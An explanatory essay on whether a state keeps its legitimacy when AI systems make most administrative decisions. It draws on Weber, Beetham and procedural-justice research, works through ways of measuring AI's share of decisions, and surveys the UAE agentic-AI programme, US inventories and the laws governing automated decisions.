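# State legitimacy when AI makes most administrative decisions

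## What state legitimacy is and how it can be judged

State legitimacy is the right of a state to hold and use power over the people who live under it. Social scientists also use the term for people's belief that the state has this right, and the two meanings are often confused. Most people encounter state power through administrative decisions, such as those about tax bills, building permits and pensions, in which a public body applies law or policy to a person, firm or case. Officials used to make all of these decisions, but public bodies now leave some to AI systems. An AI decision is one whose outcome an AI system determines, even if an official signs the letter. A state that left most of its administrative decisions to AI would still expect people to obey, but whether it still had a right to their obedience would depend on what gave it that right in the first place.

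Suppose a benefits agency refuses income support to a man who has lost his job, and he thinks it misread his circumstances. He will probably go along with the refusal anyway, because he cannot make the agency pay and an appeal takes months. But those are reasons for giving in, and a man facing a mugger has reasons of the same sort. The state needs the applicant to treat the refusal as binding because the agency had the right to decide, even though he disagrees with it.

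In *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2009) calls this attitude "losers' consent." When people share a belief in the state's legitimacy, they feel some obligation to comply with decisions they dislike, and the government can spend less on controls and sanctions. Scharpf adds that governments need more legitimacy when they ask for greater sacrifices, and less when people can opt out, as when patients avoid a national waiting list by going to a provider abroad. The man in the example can't turn to another benefits agency, and the refusal may leave him unable to pay his rent, so his case requires a high degree of legitimacy.

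### The right to rule and the belief in it

Normative legitimacy is the moral right of an authority to hold and use power over people. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, show that the two can differ greatly, citing Enron and Volkswagen, which the public considered upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wide for automated decisions in particular, partly because people rarely re-examine an institution they deal with every day. If that is right, an agency could score well in surveys of perceived legitimacy mainly because people are used to it.

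People can comply with a state without believing it is legitimate. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, observed that people may feign loyalty out of self-interest, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence of legitimacy, because applicants may respect the agency or may simply be too ill, tired or poor to appeal.

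Fairness and accuracy are also distinct from legitimacy, though people often confuse them. Even if the applicant's neighbour could assess his claim more accurately than the agency does, she would have no authority to refuse it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who would manage your money better than you do but has no right to manage it. They separate three questions about power: who may hold it, how the holder should use it, and for what ends. In their sense, legitimacy concerns the "who" question, while accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern the "how" question. They complain that most research on the legitimacy of automated decisions doesn't go beyond "how".

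The separation is not complete. A legislature can grant a power on condition that the agency uses it fairly, and an unfair decision then falls outside the power. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, also tie legitimacy much more closely to results. On their view, an authority is legitimate if it pursues the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. If they are right, a sufficiently accurate AI system could help make the state's authority legitimate, whereas on Stone and Mittelstadt's view accuracy improves the use of power without giving anyone the right to hold it.

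### Weber's three grounds for obedience

Weber sorted systems of authority into three types, according to what rulers ask people to believe about their right to rule. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because custom has given him his position, and they owe their loyalty to him personally. Custom settles part of what he may command, and beyond that he grants or withholds favours as he pleases. Under charismatic authority, people follow a prophet, a war hero or another leader because of that person's exceptional qualities. This authority will probably disappear if the leader goes for long without success, and above all without benefiting the followers. Under legal authority, now usually called rational-legal, people obey because they believe in the legality of enacted rules and in the right of those who hold office under the rules to give orders.

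The refused applicant's position would differ under each type of authority. A traditional chief could turn him away out of personal dislike, and a charismatic leader could do so on the strength of a revelation. The benefits agency has to point to a rule, and the caseworker's personal standing is irrelevant. The applicant obeys an "impersonal order", in Weber's phrase, and owes the caseworker obedience only within the limits of the caseworker's office. Weber did not expect to find any of the types in pure form. Every bureaucracy has something unbureaucratic at its head, since even in a modern state the ministers at the top need no technical qualifications for their posts.

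According to Weber, legal authority in its purest form works through a bureaucracy. Each office has defined duties, the powers needed to carry them out, and stated conditions for using compulsion. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal to them with grievances. In some hierarchies the higher office changes a decision itself, while in others it leaves the change to the office that made the decision. Officials put decisions in writing, and usually preliminary proposals too, which gives those hearing an appeal a record to examine. They apply the rules impersonally, "without hatred or passion" and so also without affection, and treat everyone in the same factual situation the same way.

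Other items on his lists concern the officials. They have technical training, are appointed to their posts, draw a salary, hope for promotion, work under strict discipline, and do not own their office or its equipment. The lists are awkward to apply to AI. Software might well satisfy the items about how an office handles cases, perhaps some of them better than clerks do, but it has no career or salary to lose, so the items about officials do not apply to it.

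*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a similar pairing in German constitutional law. An interference with freedom or property needs a basis in statute, and the person who carries it out should hold office through a chain of appointments running back through government and parliament to the voters. The state has to justify any exceptions, such as those for private bodies with superior expertise.

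The fear that the people elected to direct expert administration will lose control of it is much older than the computer. Weber thought bureaucracy was more precise and reliable than any other form of administration, and that its spread was as inevitable as that of precision machinery in factories. But he was less comfortable about who would control it, writing that non-specialists could do so only to a very limited degree and that, in the long run, the trained permanent official tends to get his way against his nominal superior, the minister.

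### Beetham's three conditions

David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, calls Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He objects that Weber defined legitimate power as power that people believe to be legitimate. Later social scientists treated legitimacy as something a government produces by persuasion. That view would imply that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of bad public relations. Beetham concedes that a defender could read Weber more generously, since Weber did examine people's grounds for belief, but still thinks the definition misdirects researchers.

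He proposes comparing how power works in a society with the standards its people hold. His example is the British electoral system, whose results had moved further and further from the shares of votes cast. He argues that, in a society that believes in representation, this weakened the system's legitimacy before people publicly acknowledged it and without any change in their beliefs. The same could happen in an administration that adopts AI. A benefits agency's practice could drift away from what the public thinks such an agency should do without any change in the polls, because few people know about the drift.

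Beetham breaks legitimacy into three conditions and gives the failure of each its own name.

| Condition | Name of the failure | What it would look like in the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Those in power acquire and use it according to established rules | Illegitimacy | The agency had no legal power to refuse, or broke the rules in refusing |
| Beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | The refusal follows the rules, but the rules clash with what people think benefits are for, or who should decide on them |
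| People express consent through their actions | Delegitimation | Claimants openly defy the agency and others join them |

The first condition is legal validity. Every system of power has some breaches of its rules, and Beetham reserves the term "chronic illegitimacy" for cases where those in power break the rules continually. Automation probably makes it easier for an occasional breach to become a continual one. A caseworker who misreads a regulation wrongs the people whose cases she handles, but a faulty system can repeat the mistake in every similar case in the country until somebody notices.

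The second condition depends on beliefs about the rightful source of authority, the qualities that make someone fit to hold power, and the common interest that the arrangement serves. A legitimacy deficit can arise because beliefs change, as when people stopped thinking that noble birth made a man fit to govern, or because circumstances change and the old justification no longer fits them. For AI decisions, the belief about fitness seems likely to matter most. People may believe that only a trained human should judge a claim for support. But they may also come to think that a machine is better qualified, which would make it easier to justify a rule that lets the machine decide.

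Consent, the third condition, must be expressed through actions such as voting, swearing an oath or concluding an agreement. Beetham counts such acts whatever their motive, because they bind those who perform them and show others that the power has support. A benefit application is hard to count as consent, because someone with no other income has to apply, and Beetham treats consent under manifest duress as defective. The consent that supports an agency is more likely the general consent that citizens give the state at elections. Withdrawal of consent would be easier to see, for example if claimants refused en masse to supply data or repay alleged debts.

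All three conditions are matters of degree. They depend on the beliefs of the state's own society, because Beetham was writing as a social scientist and deliberately left universal standards to philosophers. That makes them practical for judging a real state, but a state could satisfy all three even if its society's shared beliefs were bad. Full normative legitimacy also requires that those beliefs be defensible.

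A state that loses legitimacy can survive on incentives and force, but getting people to comply then takes effort away from its other work. Beetham compares it to a teacher who spends the lesson keeping order instead of teaching because the pupils see no value in education. A benefits agency in that position would spend more of its budget on checks and enforcement and less on getting support to the people who qualify for it.

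### Participation, process and results

Political scientists who study the European Union also sort the sources of legitimacy by the stage of government at which they arise. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in politics and the government's responsiveness to them. Output legitimacy comes from results. Scharpf's work made this pair standard, and Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued for adding throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers are accountable and whether the process between input and output is transparent and open to those with a stake in it. She describes input as government by and of the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government with the people.

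Participation, results and process do not substitute freely for one another. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) says scholars often assume that good results can offset weak participation, and that strong participation can offset poor results. Good process cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad process can discredit both. An exemplary appeals procedure would therefore not legitimize a benefit rule that had no democratic backing and left people destitute, whereas an opaque procedure could discredit a rule that parliament had passed properly and that paid the right people. These ideas were developed around EU policy-making and fit a single benefit claim only loosely.

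People may also value participation less for its own sake than they appear to. Engel reports a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to an organisation chosen at random from a list of ten, but participants could pay to replace the random choice with a system that gave them some influence. The more influence a system offered, the more they would spend to get it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most of them also expected, correctly, that other participants would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence chiefly to steer the money, rather than for the sake of input legitimacy. This was one experiment, designed with students in mind, and choosing a charity is very different from running a welfare state. If the result generalises, some citizens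 might give up a good deal of influence over administration in return for outcomes they like.

Psychologists have gathered much more evidence on process. Procedural justice, the field Tom Tyler did most to establish, is the study of how fair people judge a procedure to be. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide that judgement into the fairness of the decision-making (did I have a say, was the decision-maker neutral) and the fairness of the treatment (did they respect me, can I trust their motives). In the finding most relevant to a refused claim, people who had called the police for help judged them mainly by how they had handled the request, even though about 30% reported that the police had not solved their problem.

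This evidence comes mostly from policing, courts, health and workplaces, and it concerns perceived legitimacy. An agency could be courteous and attentive while acting outside the law. The effect seems to depend on who the authority is. In one experiment that Tyler and Mentovich describe, disrespectful treatment by an experimenter lowered the self-esteem of students at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wore a Berkeley sweater but not when he wore a Stanford one. People are apparently more affected by how an authority treats them when it represents their own group. Studies of police officers and doctors cannot settle whether software can represent a group in this sense.

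### An order for the tests

Someone who has to judge a real state can turn these ideas into questions and take them in roughly this order.

1. How much of the administration does AI decide? The count should include decisions that an official only signs. If the share is small, trouble in one agency may say little about the state.
2. Does the law allow it? This is Beetham's condition of legal validity at its plainest.
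3. Do the decisions still apply rules? Weber's legal authority needs like cases to get like treatment, under norms that someone has enacted and that people can point to.
4. Does an official answer for each decision, and can the applicant get a wrong one changed? Weber's right of appeal belongs here, and so does most of throughput legitimacy.
5. Do people accept AI decisions, and for what reasons?
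6. Does their acceptance, or their resentment, carry over to the state as a whole?
7. If the claim to govern by rules has weakened, could something else bear the weight, such as better results or a public say in how the systems work?
8. Could the state return the decisions to people within a tolerable time and at a tolerable cost? Voters who cannot undo an arrangement have little left to consent to.

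Law and rules come before opinion in judging legitimacy because public support does not make a breach of law lawful. Opinion still matters because testing Beetham's condition of shared belief requires finding out what people believe.

The answers can point to three outcomes. The first is that legitimacy carries over, and the AI system is a new tool for the same kind of authority. This happens if the state can give a refused applicant the same reasons as before to accept the refusal: his representatives passed a law that sets conditions, he does not meet them, officials would treat anyone else in his position the same way, and a named office will review the refusal if he objects.

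Legitimacy erodes if the state keeps giving the same justification for its decisions while that justification becomes less true. For example, an agency may still cite the law when nobody can show which condition the applicant failed, or still offer an appeal when the official who hears it cannot change anything. Erosion is a matter of degree and can affect one agency but not another. It can also happen well before public opinion changes, as in Beetham's account of British elections.

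The type of legitimacy changes when the state gives a different reason to obey. It might tell an applicant to accept a refusal because the system is right more often than any caseworker, whether or not anyone can state the rule it followed. Weber classified authority by the claim that rulers make, so a new claim means a new type of authority, which people might find more or less convincing than the old one. Engel argues that legitimacy is not "technology neutral" and thinks AI could strengthen or weaken it. But he reads Weber's rational type as government that solves real social problems, whereas Weber's text bases it on a belief in the legality of rules. An agency that made better decisions by obscure means could claim to have kept its old legitimacy on Engel's reading, but on Weber's text it would be giving the applicant a new reason to obey, and he would have to decide whether it was good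 enough.

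## Measuring how much of administration AI decides

Computers were deciding administrative cases decades before language models existed, so a count of AI decisions has to begin with the decisions older systems took over. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch organisations through this change and divides it into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the people concerned and decide each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through a computer whose forms and decision trees leave them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, or answer questions and objections.

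Officials at the Dutch student grants office originally had enormous latitude. They gave one girl less than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department turned down a student he had seen arriving by car. The first computers, introduced in the mid-1960s, only stored information and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They "merely pressed a button", although they were still officially assessing the applications. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves, so the typing jobs began to disappear too.

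Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Now a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends out a fixed fine. A missing sign no longer lowers the fine, because the law allows no reduction. No official considers the circumstances unless the driver appeals, and few drivers do.

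An agency's stage is only a rough guide to who makes its decisions. Bovens and Zouridis place the grants office of 1986 at the screen level because people still handled the forms, but those people decided nothing. The button-pressers of the early 1980s may not have decided much either. The count depends on who determined the outcome, which can change years before the job titles do.

Both organisations were also easy to automate. They handled huge numbers of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into software. Laws that list the interests an official must weigh are much harder to program, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would also be automated. Language models weaken this constraint because they can process a letter or a medical report and produce a reasoned answer without anyone having written a decision tree.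 Mass programmes with precise rules are therefore no longer the only candidates for automation, although the models' answers may be wrong or unlawful.

### Kinds of system

The kind of software matters as much as its share of the work. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what officials and citizens can do with them, for example whether an auditor can inspect their reasoning.

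A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written out. Several US states use such systems, including Florida's ACCESS, to determine who qualifies for benefits. When these systems fail, it is usually because someone coded the policy wrongly. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. Some learned models are simple enough for experts to inspect. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which variables raise the score. Others, such as deep neural networks, are too complex for that, so auditors have to run test cases and examine the outputs.

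Language models belong to the second, opaque type. Usually an outside company trains them for general purposes and the agency adapts them with instructions, so the agency controls less of what goes into them. New York City used one in a chatbot for business owners, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language-model agent can also look up a record, fill in a form or query another agency's database, and move from one step to the next without a fresh request. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot. Its developers are extending it to fetch information from public databases and hope it will one day coordinate different agencies' AI agents.

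Scholars disagree about whether rule-based systems are AI, and the answer can greatly change the count. AI has decided most Dutch speeding cases since the 1990s if these systems are included, but possibly none if they are not. It seems best to give separate figures for rule-based systems and learned models, because an official can look up the written condition that led a rule-based system to refuse someone, whereas a learned model's refusal may have no such condition.

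Researchers often blur these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support. A paper may, for example, study one county's scoring tool but present its findings as applying to AI in government generally.

### Cases, rules and policies

A government can use AI to decide claims, to write the rules under which officials decide them, or to choose the policies behind those rules.

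Writing the software already involves some rule-making. Bovens and Zouridis point out that designers have to settle what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it. An administrative court later rejected the way the designers of the Dutch student finance system had turned the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm. Those designers had made a rule without being elected or asked to legislate. AI systems now write a good deal of software, so they could make such choices without anyone deciding that they should.

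Some governments are openly bringing AI into the making of rules and policy. The Trump administration has reportedly signalled that it wants to use AI in making federal regulations, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*. In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a system of 32 AI advisers. They analyse policies and legislation, assess the likely effects and make recommendations to ministers, according to the technology site tbreak (2026).

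The percentage of cases decided by AI cannot show how much of administration AI decides, because it leaves out who made the rules. If officials decide every claim by hand under a rule that an AI system drafted and nobody seriously examined, AI's share of the decisions is 0%, yet it has influenced all of them. Software could also settle every claim under a precise statute that parliament debated line by line, which would put AI's share at 100% even though parliament set the policy. Anyone judging a state therefore has to ask about rules and policies separately from cases. The answer will probably be a description of who drafted and who checked them, since policy choices have no natural unit to count.

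### One agency, several percentages

Even for individual cases, "most decisions" can mean several things. Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000,000 claims a year. An AI system settles the small, simple claims alone. For larger claims, it drafts a decision that an official signs, and officials decide the largest ones themselves. A refused claim counts as zero in the average awards below.

| Who decides | Claims | Average award | Total awarded | Share of claims | Share of money |
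|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900,000 | £500 | £450 million | 90% | 36% |
| AI drafts, an official signs | 80,000 | £5,000 | £400 million | 8% | 32% |
| Officials alone | 20,000 | £20,000 | £400 million | 2% | 32% |
| All claims | 1,000,000 | £1,250 | £1,250 million | 100% | 100% |

AI alone decides about a third of the money, but if the drafts are counted, it is involved in 98% of claims and 68% of the money. A minister could truthfully cite the first figure to reassure parliament, and a critic could truthfully reply with the other two.

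A signed draft still counts as an AI decision unless the official examined it properly and could have changed it. AI's real share of the money is therefore between 36% and 68%. It passes half once officials sign more than 35,000 average drafts without examining them properly, because 35,000 awards of £5,000 add £175 million and bring the AI total to £625 million, half of the agency's spending. Whether AI decides most of that spending thus depends on how carefully a few officials read the drafts, and so on how much time they have, which may be little. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) takes the description in its title from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

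The share of claims is the right measure for questions about contact between people and the state. It shows how many claimants have dealt only with a machine, which one needs to know before asking whether the public accepts AI decisions. It also gives an idea of how far an error could spread. If a fault affected 1% of the claims AI settles alone, that would be 9,000 claims. And it indicates how many cases officials would have to take on if the agency switched the system off.

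Money is the better measure for auditors, finance committees and others who want to know who controls public spending, but it is a poor guide to what is at stake for claimants. A £500 award that decides whether a family can pay its rent may matter more than a larger award to someone with savings. Refusals distort the measure more seriously, because a refused claim adds nothing to the total. If the AI system started refusing thousands of valid claims, its share of the money would fall and the agency would appear less automated. Weighting each claim by the amount the claimant stood to receive would avoid this, but the agency would have to record that amount.

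The drafts matter most for establishing who answers for a decision, because each carries the name of an official who may not really have decided. For judging whether government still follows rules, the relevant measure is discretion, the room the law leaves to choose between outcomes. Counting claims or money helps little with that question. If every competent clerk would settle the 900,000 small claims the same way, handing them over moves very little judgement from people to machines. It moves a great deal if the claims include questions such as whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work.

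A single national percentage mostly reflects whichever agency makes the most decisions, so separate figures for each type of decision are more informative. Suppose the same state also runs a traffic agency that issues 9,000,000 automatic fines a year. AI then makes 99% of all 10,000,000 decisions, counting the benefit claims it settles alone. If the benefits agency gave every claim back to its officials, the national figure would still be 90%.

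### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE's leaders say their government will be the first in the world to deploy AI agents on a large scale. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move 50% of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agents within two years. In the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers and heads of agencies will be assessed partly on how quickly they make the change.

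According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the cabinet's first phase covers services for citizens, residents and businesses, along with general public services. Each ministry or federal body has a team under its minister or head, and the team sets its own targets and indicators. This arrangement is weak for measurement because ministers whose careers depend on fast adoption oversee the teams that define adoption.

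In May, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, presented five strands of work to more than 400 senior officials. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) lists the strands as training, technology and data, internal operations such as finance and procurement, strategy and governance, and public services. The government plans to train all 80,000 federal employees and link the training to promotions and appointments. Al Gergawi wants these employees to be able to produce as much as 800,000. If the same staff had to check ten times as much work, they would have about a tenth of the time for each item.

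*UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Accenture among the companies helping with the training.

The UAE cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026 and endorsed a platform called FedAI, short for the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem. The platform will let government bodies develop and run agents on government-controlled infrastructure and share systems, so that each ministry need not build its own (CairoScene, *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform*, 2026). Two days after the approval, the government announced the platform's first 17 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE-based firm Arabic.AI (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The strategy aims to keep at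 least 90% of agentic models and systems within secure government infrastructure, but a state that hosts a system itself can still depend on the company that supplies it.

Officials have described the human role mostly in general terms. The programme's policy and strategy strand follows the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (Webindia123, 2026). Al Gergawi says that AI frees people and does not replace them. The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, has given the most concrete account. He told a conference in October that the federal government has a "control tower" that logs what the agents do and how they reach decisions (Khalil, *Omar Al Olama*, 2026). Employees and other AI systems can audit the logs continuously. Al Olama also called for firm limits to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or fire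 weapons.

None of these statements reserves a particular administrative decision for a person. An official who reads the control tower's logs supervises many decisions, most of which will already have taken effect. This supervision could catch a system going badly wrong, but the official does not decide whether a particular applicant gets a permit and may never have seen the application.

The results so far are much smaller than the targets. In May the government launched its first agents, which cover procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. Al Gergawi said then that his own ministry was running about 140 AI assistants. In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*. These are counts of tools and projects, and they don't show how many tax or permit decisions the agents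 have made, or whether the agents decide at all. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) uses the word "aid", and an agent that picks out tax returns for an inspector has far less power than one that issues the tax bill. Nearly all the information comes from the government or from media that relay its statements.

The targets and their deadline are both unclear. In April the aim was autonomous decision-making, but by November Ata was describing a move to models "supported by" agents, which could include a service where an agent only sorts incoming applications. Two years from the April announcement would end in spring 2028, but in October Al Olama was still speaking of the next two years.

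*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. An office that already gets more than 53% of its decisions right cannot raise that share by 90%, because the result would exceed 100%. Officials may mean that errors should fall by 90%, which would be demanding but possible. They would have to publish the current error rate before anyone could check whether they had met that target.

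Even if the government reaches 50%, the figure will be weak evidence of who makes the decisions. The hypothetical benefits agency might count as one service moved to AI, and it would count the same if its AI agents drafted 80,000 decisions without settling any.

### What democracies report

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form. That could mean anything from a website chatbot to automatic tax bills. The working group, whose members come from governments, warns that AI agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

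The United States discloses more than most countries because federal agencies must by law report how they use AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest inventory at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Only about half of these, 1,818, are in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Because that figure includes pilots, fewer still are in routine use. Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. When the news site FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who has analysed the inventory, whether the rise was due to improved reporting or new uses, she said it was "probably both and also NASA", whose own list had grown sharply.

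The inventory also has gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies certify that they use AI in ordinary commercial software instead of listing each use, unless the use is "high-impact", a category subject to minimum safeguards. High-impact uses probably include most of the decisions about people, but agencies differ widely in how many they disclose. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

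Even a complete inventory would count uses regardless of their size. The benefits agency would have one entry for the system that settles 900,000 claims and another for the system that drafts decisions on 80,000. A tool that summarised staff meetings would count equally as a third. In 2016 Arkansas commissioned an algorithm to assess disabled patients' needs, and it cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". An algorithm like that would also count as one entry.

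The published figures therefore show that the governments of the UAE and the United States are using more AI, but not whether it decides most administrative cases in either country. The Dutch cases show that a computer can take over nearly all of a large programme's routine decisions. To learn more, an auditor would have to ask each agency how many decisions of each type it made, what was at stake in them, what kind of system was involved and how many of them an official had the time and power to change. Agencies that run these systems should have the first three answers in their own records. The last is harder to establish, because an official's signature does not show whether they read the draft.

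## Whether AI decisions have a basis in law

A court can overturn an AI decision without knowing how much of the agency's other work AI does. Judges take one case at a time and check whether the agency had the power to decide it and used that power properly. The rules vary between countries, but the man refused income support could challenge the benefits agency on five main points.

Someone whose claim is refused could start by asking whether a statute allowed the refusal. An agency nearly always has a general power to decide claims, so the problem is usually the grounds the software applies. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado system that ran on more than 900 rules, none of which had gone through the public consultation that American agencies normally hold before making rules. The system refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions,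 which Colorado law did not permit.

He could also ask whether the law allowed the agency to leave the decision to a machine. Statutes typically give a power to a minister or another office-holder, who can authorise staff to use it, but it is less clear that they can authorise software. Some legislatures have removed the doubt. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law treats decisions made by the department's computer programs as decisions made by the department's head.

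A claimant could also complain that nobody considered the relevant facts. If the legal test is whether he made reasonable efforts to find work, a program that only counts his job applications hasn't applied that test. Lawyers say that a decision-maker "fetters" a discretion by applying a fixed test to cases that the law requires them to judge individually.

He might have received no reasons, or reasons that didn't tell him which condition he had failed to meet. He might also find that no court or tribunal can review the refusal, or that there is no record for it to review. When a US appeals court considered the No-Fly List in 2008, it noted that there had been no hearing and perhaps no administrative record, as Calo and Citron recount. Crude name-matching had put military veterans and toddlers on that list.

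### The American dispute over delegated power

The US constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so agencies that make rules and decide cases have always needed a justification. The usual one is that a few hundred legislators cannot master nuclear energy, disease control and railways, so they delegate power to bodies that can acquire expertise, respond to change and deal with individual cases. Calo and Citron argue that agencies undermine this justification when they automate badly. They say officials who cannot explain or change their software lack the expertise and flexibility that justified giving them power, so Congress could just as well hire the software company directly.

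In court testimony, Arkansas officials admitted they did not know how the state's home-care algorithm worked. The agency and its partners also conceded that they had missed errors the patients' lawyers found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court stopped the state from using the system.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, argue instead that government AI fits well within existing law. They made the full case in a longer article, *Regulating by Robot*, to which Calo and Citron reply. American constitutional law lets Congress delegate a power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Coglianese and Lehr reason that a machine-learning system always has such a principle, because its designers must give it a mathematical goal. They add that an algorithm has no interests of its own, so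 the usual worry about handing public power to private parties does not apply. In a summary of the article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) expect AI to improve accuracy and efficiency and reduce human bias, though they want officials to remain available to deal with the public empathically.

Calo and Citron object that this applies a legal test without asking what the test is for. It also seems to confuse the intelligible principle that Congress gives the agency with the mathematical goal that the agency gives the machine. The benefits agency might tell its system to imitate past decisions or to minimise overpayments. Either goal is precise enough for a computer but could conflict with a statute under which everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to support.

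Even so, an American court would probably not find the delegation unconstitutional. The Supreme Court kept the lenient "intelligible principle" test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025, and a benefits statute with detailed conditions would pass it easily. Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that the delegation would be upheld, but the reason is the statute's detailed conditions rather than the software's goal.

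*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Supporters of this view compare AI to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but needn't explain how it works. The comparison suits a model that measures a single fact, but it is less convincing for a system that reads a whole file and refuses the claim, because a refusal is a legal conclusion and the applicant needs to know which condition led to it. Human decisions can also be hard to account for. A 2011 study found that the grant rates of the fifteen most active judges in one US Social Security office ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

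Calo and Citron's argument has its own weaknesses. Their examples come from lawsuits, which they acknowledge over-represent disasters. Most of the examples involve state agencies, but the argument about Congress concerns federal ones. Judges stopped some of these systems using existing law, which gives some support to Coglianese and Lehr. Expertise also does little to explain why clerks decide routine claims, since a legislature that wants an income limit applied a million times needs staff more than specialists. The argument is therefore strongest where the law requires officials to use judgment.

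American law has also changed since they wrote. They point out that courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes partly because of agency expertise. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, so an agency's expertise now carries less weight in court, whether or not the agency uses AI.

Much of the disagreement is about what agencies will be like in practice. Coglianese and Lehr are writing about agencies that use AI sensibly. Calo and Citron accept that officials could become experts in their own systems, but are sceptical after two decades of evidence. An agency can be tested by asking its staff to explain a refusal and then to correct a fault in the software, and seeing whether they can do either without calling the supplier.

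### What the law allows elsewhere

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore pass a law permitting such decisions, so the article mainly requires public agencies to have statutory authority for them. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, but the proposal keeps the exception for decisions authorised by law.

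The benefits agency would need such a statute for the 900,000 claims that AI settles alone, and might also need one for the 80,000 drafts that officials sign. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An official who signs whatever the system drafts is in much the same position as that lender. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

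Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most such decisions by machine if they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which many benefit claims contain.

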